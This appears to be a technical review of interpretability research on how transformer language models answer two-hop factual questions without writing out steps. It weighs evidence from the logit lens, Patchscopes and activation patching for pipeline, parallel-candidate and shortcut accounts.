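# Parallel paths and two-stage pipelines in the implicit multi-hop reasoning of language models

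## Two-hop questions and the rival accounts of how a model answers them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In implicit multi-hop reasoning, the model combines two or more facts to answer a question without writing down any step in between. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". That seems to take two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

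Implicit reasoning is usually contrasted with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, such as "Dallas is in Texas", before its answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and immediately answers "Austin", any intermediate step exists only as numbers inside the network, and it's not obvious that there was one. The network might have produced "Texas" first and then used it to find "Austin". It might have kept several U.S. states as candidates at once, or gone directly from Dallas to Austin, since plenty of text mentions the two cities together. All three processes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the network used.

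Researchers write such a question as g(f(x)), where x is the subject, Dallas. The function f is "the state containing", and its result f(x) is the bridge entity, Texas, which the question never names. The function g is "the capital of", and g(f(x)) is the final answer, Austin. The first hop runs from subject to bridge entity and the second from bridge entity to answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the same notation for a wide range of tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and translating a word's antonym into Spanish.

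The notation g(f(x)) describes the question but not how a model computes the answer. A lookup table with the entry "Dallas: Austin" also computes g(f(x)), without storing Texas as an intermediate step.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the results of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies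 the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, and much factual recall happens there. For example, where the residual stream represents Dallas, an MLP layer can add a component that represents Texas. For single facts, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model first enriches the subject's vector with many attributes, and attention then moves the requested attribute to the last position. The roles overlap, though. The same paper found that attention parameters often store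 the mapping from subject to attribute, and that MLP layers do some of the extraction.

Word order also affects where each hop can happen. In the Dallas prompt, the words "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas", so attention at the "Dallas" position can draw on them. The first hop could therefore happen at "Dallas" and the second at "is", the last position. If the prompt named Dallas before the relations, attention at the "Dallas" position could not draw on them.

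A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip from the first layer to the last. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has its own weights. This limits how a model can answer two-hop questions. If it identifies Texas in layer 20, but only the weights of layer 12 hold the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, it cannot use that fact during the rest of the pass. Chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "Texas", that token is processed from the first layer and passes through layer 12. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, treats the number of layers as the main bottleneck for implicit reasoning.

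The additive structure, by contrast, favors running several computations at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs is exactly a sum of separate paths from input to output, each of which raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Full-size models don't split up as neatly, but their layers still add to a shared sum, so two different computations can both raise the score of "Austin", and the architecture doesn't force the model to use only one.

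### Reading and changing hidden states

Most of the evidence on implicit reasoning comes from three tools, and many of the disagreements are about what the tools can establish.

The least computationally demanding method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in a post called *interpreting GPT*. It takes the hidden state h at a middle layer, computes softmax(W · norm(h)), and lists the words that score highest. Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the output matrix, which the model normally applies only at the end. The result is what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, gives a two-hop example from the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the words "spider" and "legs" appear among the top candidates after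 layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. This is suggestive, but a clear reading doesn't prove that later layers use the bridge entity. "Spider" might appear just because it is associated with webs, and play no part in producing "eight". The lens can also miss a bridge entity that is present. Early layers often yield gibberish because they encode information differently from the last one, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

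*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own ability to write text to decode its hidden states. The method runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and position. It then runs the model on a second, unrelated prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and lets the model continue. The second prompt might be a list of words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model naturally continues by naming whatever is now in the placeholder. This can decode early layers where the logit lens mostly fails. With the last token of "Alexander the Great", successive layers gave descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. However, the layers after the patch keep computing, so a saved state that represents only Dallas could come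 out as "Texas" because the second run did the first hop itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that nothing else from the source prompt can enter the second run, so whatever comes out was at least derivable from the saved state. This is a weaker claim than that the state contained it, which matters whenever a study dates an entity's appearance by the earliest layer at which Patchscopes can decode it.

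Activation patching changes a model's computation and measures the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic method, which is to pick two prompts that differ in one respect, save an activation from a run on one, insert it into a run on the other, and compare the outputs. For a two-hop question, one could insert an activation from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt and see whether the answer moves from Austin to Sacramento. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether it is necessary to keep that answer. Neither result implies the other. Of these tools, only patching gives direct evidence about whether the model uses a piece of information. However, a whole residual-stream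 vector from a late layer may already contain "Sacramento" alongside "California", in which case a successful swap doesn't show how the second hop works. The results also hold only for the kinds of prompts tested.

### The compositionality gap

Another measure, the compositionality gap, is purely behavioural. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it answers both hops correctly when asked separately. Press and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, which tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

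A study can report the gap as a share of all two-hop questions, or as a share of those for which the model answers both separate hops correctly. If a model answers both hops correctly for 60 of 100 questions, and gets the combined question right for 36 of those 60, the gap is the remaining 24 questions, which is 24% by the first measure and 40% by the second. Khandelwal and Pavlick's written definition fits either measure, but their comparison of models, which extends the finding to newer ones, plots the second.

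A gap shows that a model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them in a single pass, but it doesn't show why. If the model works hop by hop, the first hop may finish too late for the second. If it relies on stored links between subject and answer, it may lack the link for that question. Correct answers don't distinguish the two accounts either, since a model with many memorised links could have a small gap without ever combining facts.

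### Four strategies for one banana

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) illustrates four ways a model could arrive at "y" when asked for the first letter of the color of a banana.

- One bridge entity. The model extracts the color, "yellow", and then extracts the first letter of "yellow".
- One direct extraction. The model treats "first letter of its color" as a single attribute of bananas and looks it up in one step.
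- Word association. The words "banana", "color" and "letter" each have some statistical connection to "y", and together they make it the likeliest output.
- A distribution over bridge entities. The model extracts several possible colors, say yellow, brown and green, with different strengths. The second step works on all of them at once and yields y, b and g with corresponding strengths.

Shalev and colleagues use statistical evidence from Llama and Mistral models to argue for the distributional account. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show direct causality, and that a model may well combine strategies or switch between them depending on the question.

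Direct extraction and word association are easy to confuse because both skip the bridge entity, but only direct extraction needs a stored link between the subject and the particular compound attribute. In the Dallas case, "capital" could raise the score of every capital city and "Dallas" could raise the score of everything Texan, and Austin would score highest because it gets both increases. This kind of additive recall is a more serious rival than the name "word association" suggests, because it would answer many real geography questions correctly and would look like reasoning from the outside.

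The drawing omits a newer rival, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Layer-Order Inversion* and call a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. On this account, early MLP layers recall a broad range of related facts at several token positions, including facts that belong to later hops, and deeper attention layers then select the answer from what has accumulated. The accumulated information may well include the bridge entity, but the bridge entity need not appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues are arguing against the two-stage pipeline, the view that a model resolves each hop in a separate stretch of layers, in order, with each result feeding the next. The single bridge entity and the distribution over bridge entities are both versions of that view.

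### What "parallel" can mean

The word "parallel" comes up constantly in this literature, for at least three different things.

Parallel candidates are several possible bridge entities that the model carries at once, each leading to its own final answer. The distribution in the banana example consists of such candidates, and this is what Shalev and colleagues mean by "parallel reasoning processes" in their subtitle. The hops still happen one after the other, colors first and letters second.

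Parallel routes are different computations that contribute to the same answer. A model might go from Dallas to Texas to Austin and also link Dallas directly to Austin, with both routes raising the score of "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, conclude that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does roughly this on the Dallas prompt, using two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Parallel routes don't require the model to be uncertain about the state, since the two-step pipeline could represent Texas alone.

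Parallel routes make activation patching hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate, where either input is enough. If one route is disrupted, the other still produces the answer, so testing the necessity of each route separately can make both look unimportant. Some models also have backup components that activate only when the main ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from removing the bridge entity is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

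Parallel hops would mean that the model works on both hops at the same time, with neither hop needing the other's result. In a weak version, while one position is still turning Dallas into Texas, another can already use the word "capital" to favour names of capital cities in general. This only prepares for the second hop, since choosing Austin over Sacramento still requires Texas. In the strong version, information specific to Austin builds up without Texas as an input. Broad recall of the kind Liu and colleagues describe could produce this, and so could a direct link, though a direct link would leave hardly any second hop.

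Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. If the middle layers rank yellow, brown and green, and the output ranks y, b and g in the same order, that supports parallel candidates but doesn't show whether the model also uses a direct route. Likewise, a shortcut in the Dallas example doesn't show how many states the pipeline considers.

### What each account predicts

Researchers commonly use four tests. They decode the bridge entity from the hidden states, check whether it appears there before the answer, or replace it with another entity to see if the answer changes to match. They also teach a model pairs of facts, typically invented, that never appear together in training, so that it cannot learn a direct link from subject to answer.

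The table gives the predictions for pure versions of each account, using the Dallas prompt. Decoding distinguishes the accounts least, because Dallas and Texas are so closely associated that a model might represent Texas even if it doesn't use it to answer. Swapping distinguishes them much better, as long as the swap replaces the bridge entity without also introducing the new answer. The last column rests more on logic than on measurement, since a route that depends on a learned link between subject and answer can't work if training never supplied that link. Failure in that case is harder to interpret, because a pipeline also fails if the model stores the second fact only in layers that come too early.

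| Account | Decoding the bridge entity | Order of appearance | Swapping Texas for California | Facts never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one bridge entity | Texas is readable | Texas, then Austin | Answer becomes Sacramento | Works if later layers hold the second fact |
| Pipeline, parallel candidates | Texas is readable, with other states behind it | States, then their capitals | Answer shifts to Sacramento; other candidates keep some weight | Same as for one bridge entity |
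| Direct route | Texas need not be readable | No order required | Answer stays Austin | Fails |
| Additive word association | Texas may be readable as a by-product | No order required | Little or no change | Fails |
| Recall outside hop order | Texas is often readable | Austin may come first | Partial change at most | Fails where early recall needs a learned link to the answer |
| Parallel routes (pipeline plus direct route) | Texas is readable | Austin may appear early through the direct route | Sacramento gains, but the direct route still favours Austin | Only the pipeline can work, so accuracy should drop |

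## Many candidate intermediate answers at once: the statistical evidence

The main evidence for parallel candidates comes from the 2024 study by Shalev and colleagues, the source of the banana example. In their account, which they call distributional reasoning, the second hop works on a whole distribution of bridge entities. They liken this to spreading activation, a theory from cognitive psychology in which thinking of one idea partly activates the ideas connected to it.

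The evidence is almost entirely statistical. The researchers recorded the scores that middle layers give to possible bridge entities and the scores that the last layer gives to possible answers, and found that the first set predicts the second fairly well. It's much less clear that the bridge entities produce the answers, or that the model needs more than one bridge entity.

### One matrix per question

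Both sets of scores come from the logit lens, with one logit per entity. Each entity has one stand-in token, generally the first token with which the prompt could continue into its name, such as "P" for "Pound". A1 is the list of logits for all candidate bridge entities, and A2 is the list for all candidate final answers. Two equations describe a two-hop question:

A1 = f(subject)

A2 = Q2 × A1

The function f does the first hop. Q2 is a matrix with one row per final answer and one column per bridge entity, and each entry is how much a unit of support for that bridge entity raises or lowers support for that final answer. Q2 depends on the second question but not on the subject. This makes the model testable, because a matrix estimated from one group of subjects should work for any other group.

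Take the first letter of a banana's color, with invented numbers. Suppose the middle layers give yellow a score of 8, brown 5 and green 4. The matrix for "first letter of" could be:

| | yellow | brown | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying gives scores of 8 for y, 5 for b and 4 for g, so the model answers "y". For a lime, the color scores might be 3, 1 and 9. The same matrix then gives y, b and g those same scores, so the model answers "g".

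A different second question needs a different matrix. Suppose the prompt asks how many letters the color's name has. "Yellow" has six, while "brown" and "green" have five each, so the row for "six" is 1, 0, 0 and the row for "five" is 0, 1, 1. For the banana, "six" gets 8 and "five" gets 5 + 4 = 9. The answer is wrong because the combined score of the two weaker colors exceeds the score of the strongest one. A pipeline that selects only yellow would answer "six". A matrix estimated from real data would have less simple weights, some of them negative, so this exact mistake might not occur. Still, errors of this kind would be good evidence for a distribution, and Shalev and colleagues don't look for them.

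### Fourteen questions about birthplaces

Shalev and colleagues use 6,547 prompts from Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-hop questions that Press and colleagues built for their work on the compositionality gap. The prompts are of 14 types, each asking for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as its capital, currency, latitude or name in Estonian. The bridge entity is always a country, and A1 covers the 117 countries that occur as intermediate answers. Shalev and colleagues add the start of a reply to each prompt, such as "The calling code is +" for the calling-code question, so that the next token is an answer.

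They ran these prompts through four open models: Llama-2 (7 billion and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). All four date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards.

For each question type and each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the final layer's A2 from that layer's A1. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the prompts into five parts, fitting the regression on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every part had been the test set. They measured the predictions with R², the share of the variation in a final logit that the prediction accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For each question type, they averaged R² over all the possible final answers.

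### From countries to answers

From about two-thirds of the way through the network, A1 predicts the final A2 with a mean R² above 0.5. At that depth, the published figures for the 14 question types average about 0.53 for Llama-3 8B, 0.54 for Llama-2 7B, 0.58 for Llama-2 13B and 0.61 for Mistral 7B. R² varies far more between question types than between models. In Llama-2 13B, it is 0.86 for calling codes but only 0.22 for Russian country names.

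Calling codes are also the coarsest target, since the Llama-2 13B regression predicts scores for only nine possible first digits. Llama-3's calling-code figure is lower, at 0.56, possibly because it groups up to three digits into one token, while the other three models split numbers into single digits.

Explaining half the variation is a lot for a linear rule that uses 117 numbers from a vector of several thousand. The rest could come from a direct route, a second hop that isn't linear, or noise in the readings.

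Shalev and colleagues then tried to predict the output from a middle layer's scores for the final answers instead of its scores for the countries. If the model had already worked out the answers by that layer, the answer scores should predict the output better. On average over the question types, the country scores did better. This fits a pipeline in which countries come first, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because for calling codes it uses 117 country scores and only nine answer scores.

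The logit lens may also miss answers that are already there, because earlier layers can encode them differently from the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's vector affects the final vector, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses this average to translate the layer's vector before applying the output matrix. Its readings make sense in earlier layers than the logit lens's do, although roughly the first third of the network stays noisy. Repeating the comparison with the Jacobian lens would show whether the final answers are absent in the middle layers or just unreadable with the logit lens.

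The scores also change with depth in a way that suggests two stages. After the middle of the network, the scores of several countries rise at once, and the leading country sometimes becomes the most probable next token, even though a country name would make no sense there. In later layers, the countries' scores fall while those of the final answers rise. For the banana prompt in Llama-2 13B, this switch comes around layer 30 of 40. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order in another model, where the bridge entity is already strong by layer 5 and the final answer rises only afterwards. That paper tracks only the correct entity, so its results are evidence about the order of the hops but not about the number of candidates.

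An experiment in the appendix shows where the switch from countries to answers happens. Shalev and colleagues replaced the vectors at every position except the last with zeros, one layer of Llama-2 13B at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The other positions matter much less after layer 15 and hardly at all from layer 25 on. So by the time of the switch, the last position already contains nearly all the information needed for the answer. Shalev and colleagues attribute most of the switch to the MLP parts of the later layers. The experiment removes positions but doesn't alter the candidate countries, so it doesn't test whether the answer depends on them. The vector at the last position could also contain other information, such as facts about the celebrity that lead to the answer by another path.

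### Invented people and favourite fruits

Training text may already include a celebrity's birthplace, and often its capital or currency, next to the celebrity's name. To avoid such stored facts, Shalev and colleagues used questions with no correct answer.

For one set, they generated 100 invented names with Google's Gemini model and put each into all 14 question types. They fitted the ridge regression (which penalises large weights) on the real celebrities and applied it to the invented people without refitting. The predictions were less accurate but still had some predictive value, with a mean R² above 0.3. The table gives some of the published figures at two-thirds depth, with R² for real celebrities before the arrow and R² for invented people after it.

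| Question type | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.86 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| Currency symbol | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.53 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.71 → 0.50 |
| Capital | 0.39 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.48 | 0.59 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.40 |
| Russian name | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Urdu name | 0.49 → 0.07 | 0.46 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.41 |
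| Mean of all 14 types | 0.54 → 0.33 | 0.58 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.61 → 0.45 |

The other set kept real celebrities but asked about things a model is unlikely to know: the color or first letter of a person's favourite fruit, and the first letter of their favourite vegetable. For this set, the researchers fitted new regressions on 1,000 names. For Llama-2 13B, R² was 0.45 for fruit colors, 0.28 for fruit letters and 0.41 for vegetable letters. For the other models, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.56.

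Shalev and colleagues conclude that the model goes through the same process whether or not it knows the answer. The invented people do support part of this. If Q2 worked only because the model had memorised each celebrity's currency, it should have failed for people who have no recorded currency. (One of the "fictitious" names, Ryan Lewis, belongs to a well-known American music producer, but one name in a hundred can't account for the result.)

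### One candidate or several

R² could be just as large if the model settled on exactly one country in every prompt, rather than a distribution over several. For example, A1 would have a high score for France and noise everywhere else, and a regression could still learn that a high score for France goes with a high score for Paris. Most of the variation in the final logits presumably comes from differences between people born in different countries, which a single bridge entity would account for. A better test of several candidates would compare the full A1 with a version that keeps only the leading country. If the full A1 predicted the output much better, the minor candidates would contain information about it. Shalev and colleagues don't report this comparison.

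The data split may make the problem worse. With about 470 prompts per question type and 117 countries, there are on average four celebrities per country, and presumably many more for the United States. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions keeping all the people from one country in the same fold. In an ordinary random split, most people in the test set would have compatriots in the training set. The regression could then learn a typical output for French-born celebrities and return it whenever the 117 scores resemble theirs.

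Splitting by country would be a much harder test. With every Peruvian held out, the regression could learn the weights for Peru only from prompts in which Peru was a wrong candidate, usually a minor one. If those weights predicted a high score for Lima when Peru was the top candidate, that would suggest that Peru had raised Lima's score even as a minor candidate.

The rank correlations look like more direct evidence, because they compare whole lists of candidates. For each prompt, Shalev and colleagues ranked the countries by their middle-layer scores and compared this ranking with the output scores of the answers that would be correct for each country. At two-thirds depth, the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.9 or higher in 33 of the 56 combinations of model and question type and negative in seven. Results for the same question type can differ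 sharply between models. For capitals, the correlation is 0.99, 0.92 and 1.00 in three of the models but −0.10 in Llama-3 8B. For ISO numeric country codes, it is 0.95 in Mistral 7B and −0.96 in Llama-2 7B.

However, these correlations are between averages, not single prompts. Shalev and colleagues averaged the sorted lists over prompts, position by position, then correlated the top ten positions of the two averaged lists. This can produce a distribution that doesn't occur in any individual run.

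Averaging over prompts can produce a perfect rank correlation even when only one final answer per prompt has a nonzero score. For example, a model might give one final answer a score of 10 and every other answer 0 on each of 100 prompts. If the logit lens is slightly noisy, the country matching that answer might rank first in the middle layers for 60 prompts, second for 25, third for 10 and fourth for 5. The average output scores by position would then be 6, 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The average country scores would also fall with position because the countries are sorted by score, so the rank correlation would be 1.00.

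Shared answers also make the evidence harder to interpret. The calling codes of France, Italy and Spain all start with 3. If the middle layers rank these three countries at the top and the model strongly favours the digit 3, all three appear to have contributed to the answer, even if only France did. Capitals have this problem much less, so the result for capitals is more informative. It fits the theory in three models but not in Llama-3.

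The best published evidence about what happens in one forward pass is therefore the banana example, where Shalev and colleagues plot colors against letters for a single prompt in Llama-2 13B. To get stronger evidence, researchers could compute the correlation separately for every prompt, leave out the leading candidate and any country that shares its answer, and report how often the order of the remaining candidates still matches the order of their answers.

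### A common cause

Even if many candidates are active in a single pass, they may not be what produces the final answers. The subject could activate both lists separately. Suppose a celebrity's name, together with whatever the model associates with it, points strongly to France, weakly to Italy and very weakly to Spain. Text about French people mentions both France and Paris. The name could therefore raise "France" in the middle layers and, once the question has asked for a capital, raise "Paris" in later ones, without the model ever using France to find Paris. With invented scores for three celebrities:

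| Celebrity | France, Italy, Spain (middle layer) | Paris, Rome, Madrid (output) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 3, 2 | 8, 3, 2 |
| B | 2, 9, 4 | 2, 9, 4 |
| C | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |

A regression on these rows finds a Q2 with a 1 for each country's own capital and a 0 elsewhere, with an R² of 1. Adding more celebrities with the same pattern would leave the fit perfect. But the scores would be the same if the model had computed each capital's score from its country's score, so no analysis of the recorded scores alone can show whether it did. Additive word association could work this way, and so could the probabilistic recall that Liu and colleagues propose.

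Shalev and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They grant that if a model activates only yellow and then y, both might be attributes of a banana, with no link between them. But they argue that independence is harder to defend when the model activates yellow, brown and green and then y, b and g in the same order. The matching order does make coincidence unlikely, but a common cause that varies in degree could still produce it, as it does in the lists for celebrity A.

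The strength of the reply depends on the second hop, and it is stronger for the banana example that introduced the theory than for most of the questions used to test it. Hardly any text connects bananas with the letter g, so it's difficult to see how "banana" would make "g" more likely except through "green". But the main dataset consists of questions like those that link a French celebrity to Paris, the euro or a French-sounding place name, and these connections are very common in text.

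The results for invented people, such as Luna Patel and Lucas Ramirez, also count against a stored link from a particular person to a particular answer. They don't rule out a common cause, because names carry hints about nationality. "Patel" can make the model favor India and the rupee separately, just as a real celebrity's name can, so a regression trained on real people would still work on the invented ones.

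The favourite-fruit questions seem to be the most convincing part of the study on this point. A model is unlikely to have learned a direct association between a particular singer and the first letter of a fruit, yet the fruit scores explain between about a quarter and just under half of the variation in the letter scores, depending on the model. This favours a real second hop, but it doesn't show how many fruits are involved, since a model that produced only one fruit per singer would also give a fit.

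Shalev and colleagues leave causality to later work. They also note that all their questions have a similar structure, and that the method can't handle categories such as years, which have no clear stand-in token.

### Raising one minor candidate

An intervention on a losing candidate could decide the matter. Take celebrity A, for whom France leads with 8 and Italy follows with 3. At the last position, shortly before the switch from countries to capitals, one would increase the strength of Italy, leave France and everything else alone, and let the model finish. The accounts make different predictions as the push grows:

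| Account | Italy raised from 3 to 6, still behind France | Italy raised to 10, ahead of France |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over candidates | Rome rises, Paris and Madrid stay put | Rome rises further and overtakes Paris |
| One bridge entity | Little or no change | Rome replaces Paris |
| Subject activates both lists | No change | No change |

The middle column matters most because only the distributional account predicts that a candidate that still trails another will raise the score of its own answer and no others. The measurement should use logits because probabilities must add up to one, so a rise for Rome would automatically lower Paris and Madrid.

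The experiment needs one more control, for word similarity. Related words tend to have similar vectors in a language model's output matrix, so pushing the residual stream towards "Italy" may slightly raise the score of "Rome" without a second hop. Repeating the same push under a different question would test for this. If the prompt asks for the internet domain, the push should raise the score of "it" and have little effect on "Rome". If "Rome" rises equally under both questions, the rise would be a side effect of word similarity.

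*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a patching method that could be adapted for this. The method measures how strongly a layer's vector points towards each of two words, then swaps the two strengths and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A small modification would increase one strength without changing the other. The basic method covers only single-token words, but this limit is tolerable because many country names are single tokens.

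Later studies have come close. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) changes the correct entity at one hop while keeping the entities at the other hops fixed. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that takes both images and text was shown a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After an intervention on the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", but a similar intervention failed on a question about airport codes. The researchers also kept tokens for the final answer out of the components they selected, which addresses part of the word-similarity problem.

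Swapping the bridge entity in this way can provide evidence against a pure common cause, but it can't show whether the model uses a distribution over candidates or a single bridge entity, because both lead to the same answer (last column of the table). No later study appears to have strengthened a candidate without making it the top candidate, or to have refitted the regression with each country's celebrities kept together.

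## Reading the layers: is the first hop finished before the second begins?

If a model finds Austin by way of Texas, it has to identify Texas first. In a transformer, "first" mostly means "in an earlier layer", so researchers have tried to check the order by reading hidden states layer by layer. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity usually becomes readable before the answer, provided one reads the hidden states at the subject. On longer questions the order sometimes reverses, and it's unclear whether the model or the reading method is responsible.

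### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tests the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its dataset has 45,595 pairs of prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covers 52 combinations of relations. One prompt in each pair requires two hops ("The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is"), and the other names the bridge entity ("The mother of Stevie Wonder is").

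For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". This entity recall score is hard to interpret alone, so they compared it with the score after changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model resolves the description, the original prompt should give the higher score in more than half of the comparisons.

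At the best layer, Llama 2 7B's score for the intermediate entity, such as "Stevie Wonder", was higher on the original prompt than on the altered one in 71% of song replacements and 63% of relation replacements. For the 70B model, the figures were 78% and 76%. The relation replacements are better evidence because they keep the song title. The title "Superstition" might raise the score of "Stevie Wonder" by association alone, and replacing the song removes that association too.

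The 71% comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7B model. Its output at that position only helps to predict the next word and isn't available to later positions, so whatever the model recalls there can't help it find the singer's mother. The relation test peaks at layer 20, early enough for later layers to use the result.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state h in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

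h(α) = h + α × (gradient of the recall score)

They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for the one-hop prompt. They measured closeness with the consistency score, the negative average of the two cross-entropies between the predicted distributions. If the model gives the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, a real second hop should produce the same wrong name for both prompts. The consistency score would register that match, but checking for the right answer would miss it.

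In the 7B model, higher recall went with higher consistency in 64% of prompts at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance. The results for the larger models were similar, at 65% and 61%. The 7B model passed both tests on 46% of prompts with song replacements and 38% with relation replacements, compared with 25% by chance.

The weak second hop may reflect a limit of current architectures or training, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but the two tests aren't equally demanding. Replacing a song title changes everything the model computes from that word on. The nudge changes only one position in one layer, in a direction taken from the logit lens, and the second hop may use a different direction for the bridge entity. For similar reasons, Yang and colleagues regard their results as a possible lower bound. But the second test records only the sign of a derivative, so a negligible effect counts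 as much as a large one, and the 64% isn't an estimate of how often the model uses the bridge entity.

Averages also hide large differences between relations. For prompts about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded 82% to 89% of the time across the three models. In 12 of the 52 relation combinations, the 70B model passed both tests more than 64% of the time at its best layer. Yang and colleagues write that up to 23% of combinations show the complete pathway in more than 80% of cases, but their threshold for the two hops together is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

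### From "Imagine" to "is"

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to locate each step in the model's layers. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. On their account, early layers identify the performer of "Imagine" as John Lennon at the position of "Imagine". Attention in the middle layers then carries information about him to the last position, "is", where later layers identify his spouse.

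The researchers started with 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by a simple shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". From the roughly 70,000 questions that remained, they drew two sets for each of six models. The first has 172 to 656 questions, depending on the model, for which the model correctly answered both the full question and the first hop alone. The second has 202 to 595 questions that the model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

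Biran and colleagues mainly used Patchscopes, with a second prompt that elicits an entity's name and a short description of it. They applied it to every layer and looked for the bridge entity or the answer in the output. The table shows the share of correctly answered questions for which they found it, and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at the subject | Bridge entity at the last position | Answer at the last position |
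|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

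In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the subject between 3.6 and 9.2 layers before the answer appears at the last position. This is the main evidence that the first hop comes before the second.

In three of the four Llama models, the answer on average becomes readable at the last position before the bridge entity does. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if the last position received "John Lennon" and then looked up his spouse. But the two averages cover different sets of questions. In Llama 2 13B, for example, the bridge entity was readable at the last position for only 34% of questions and the answer for 71%. It's also possible that attention passes on information about Lennon in a form that Patchscopes doesn't decode as his name.

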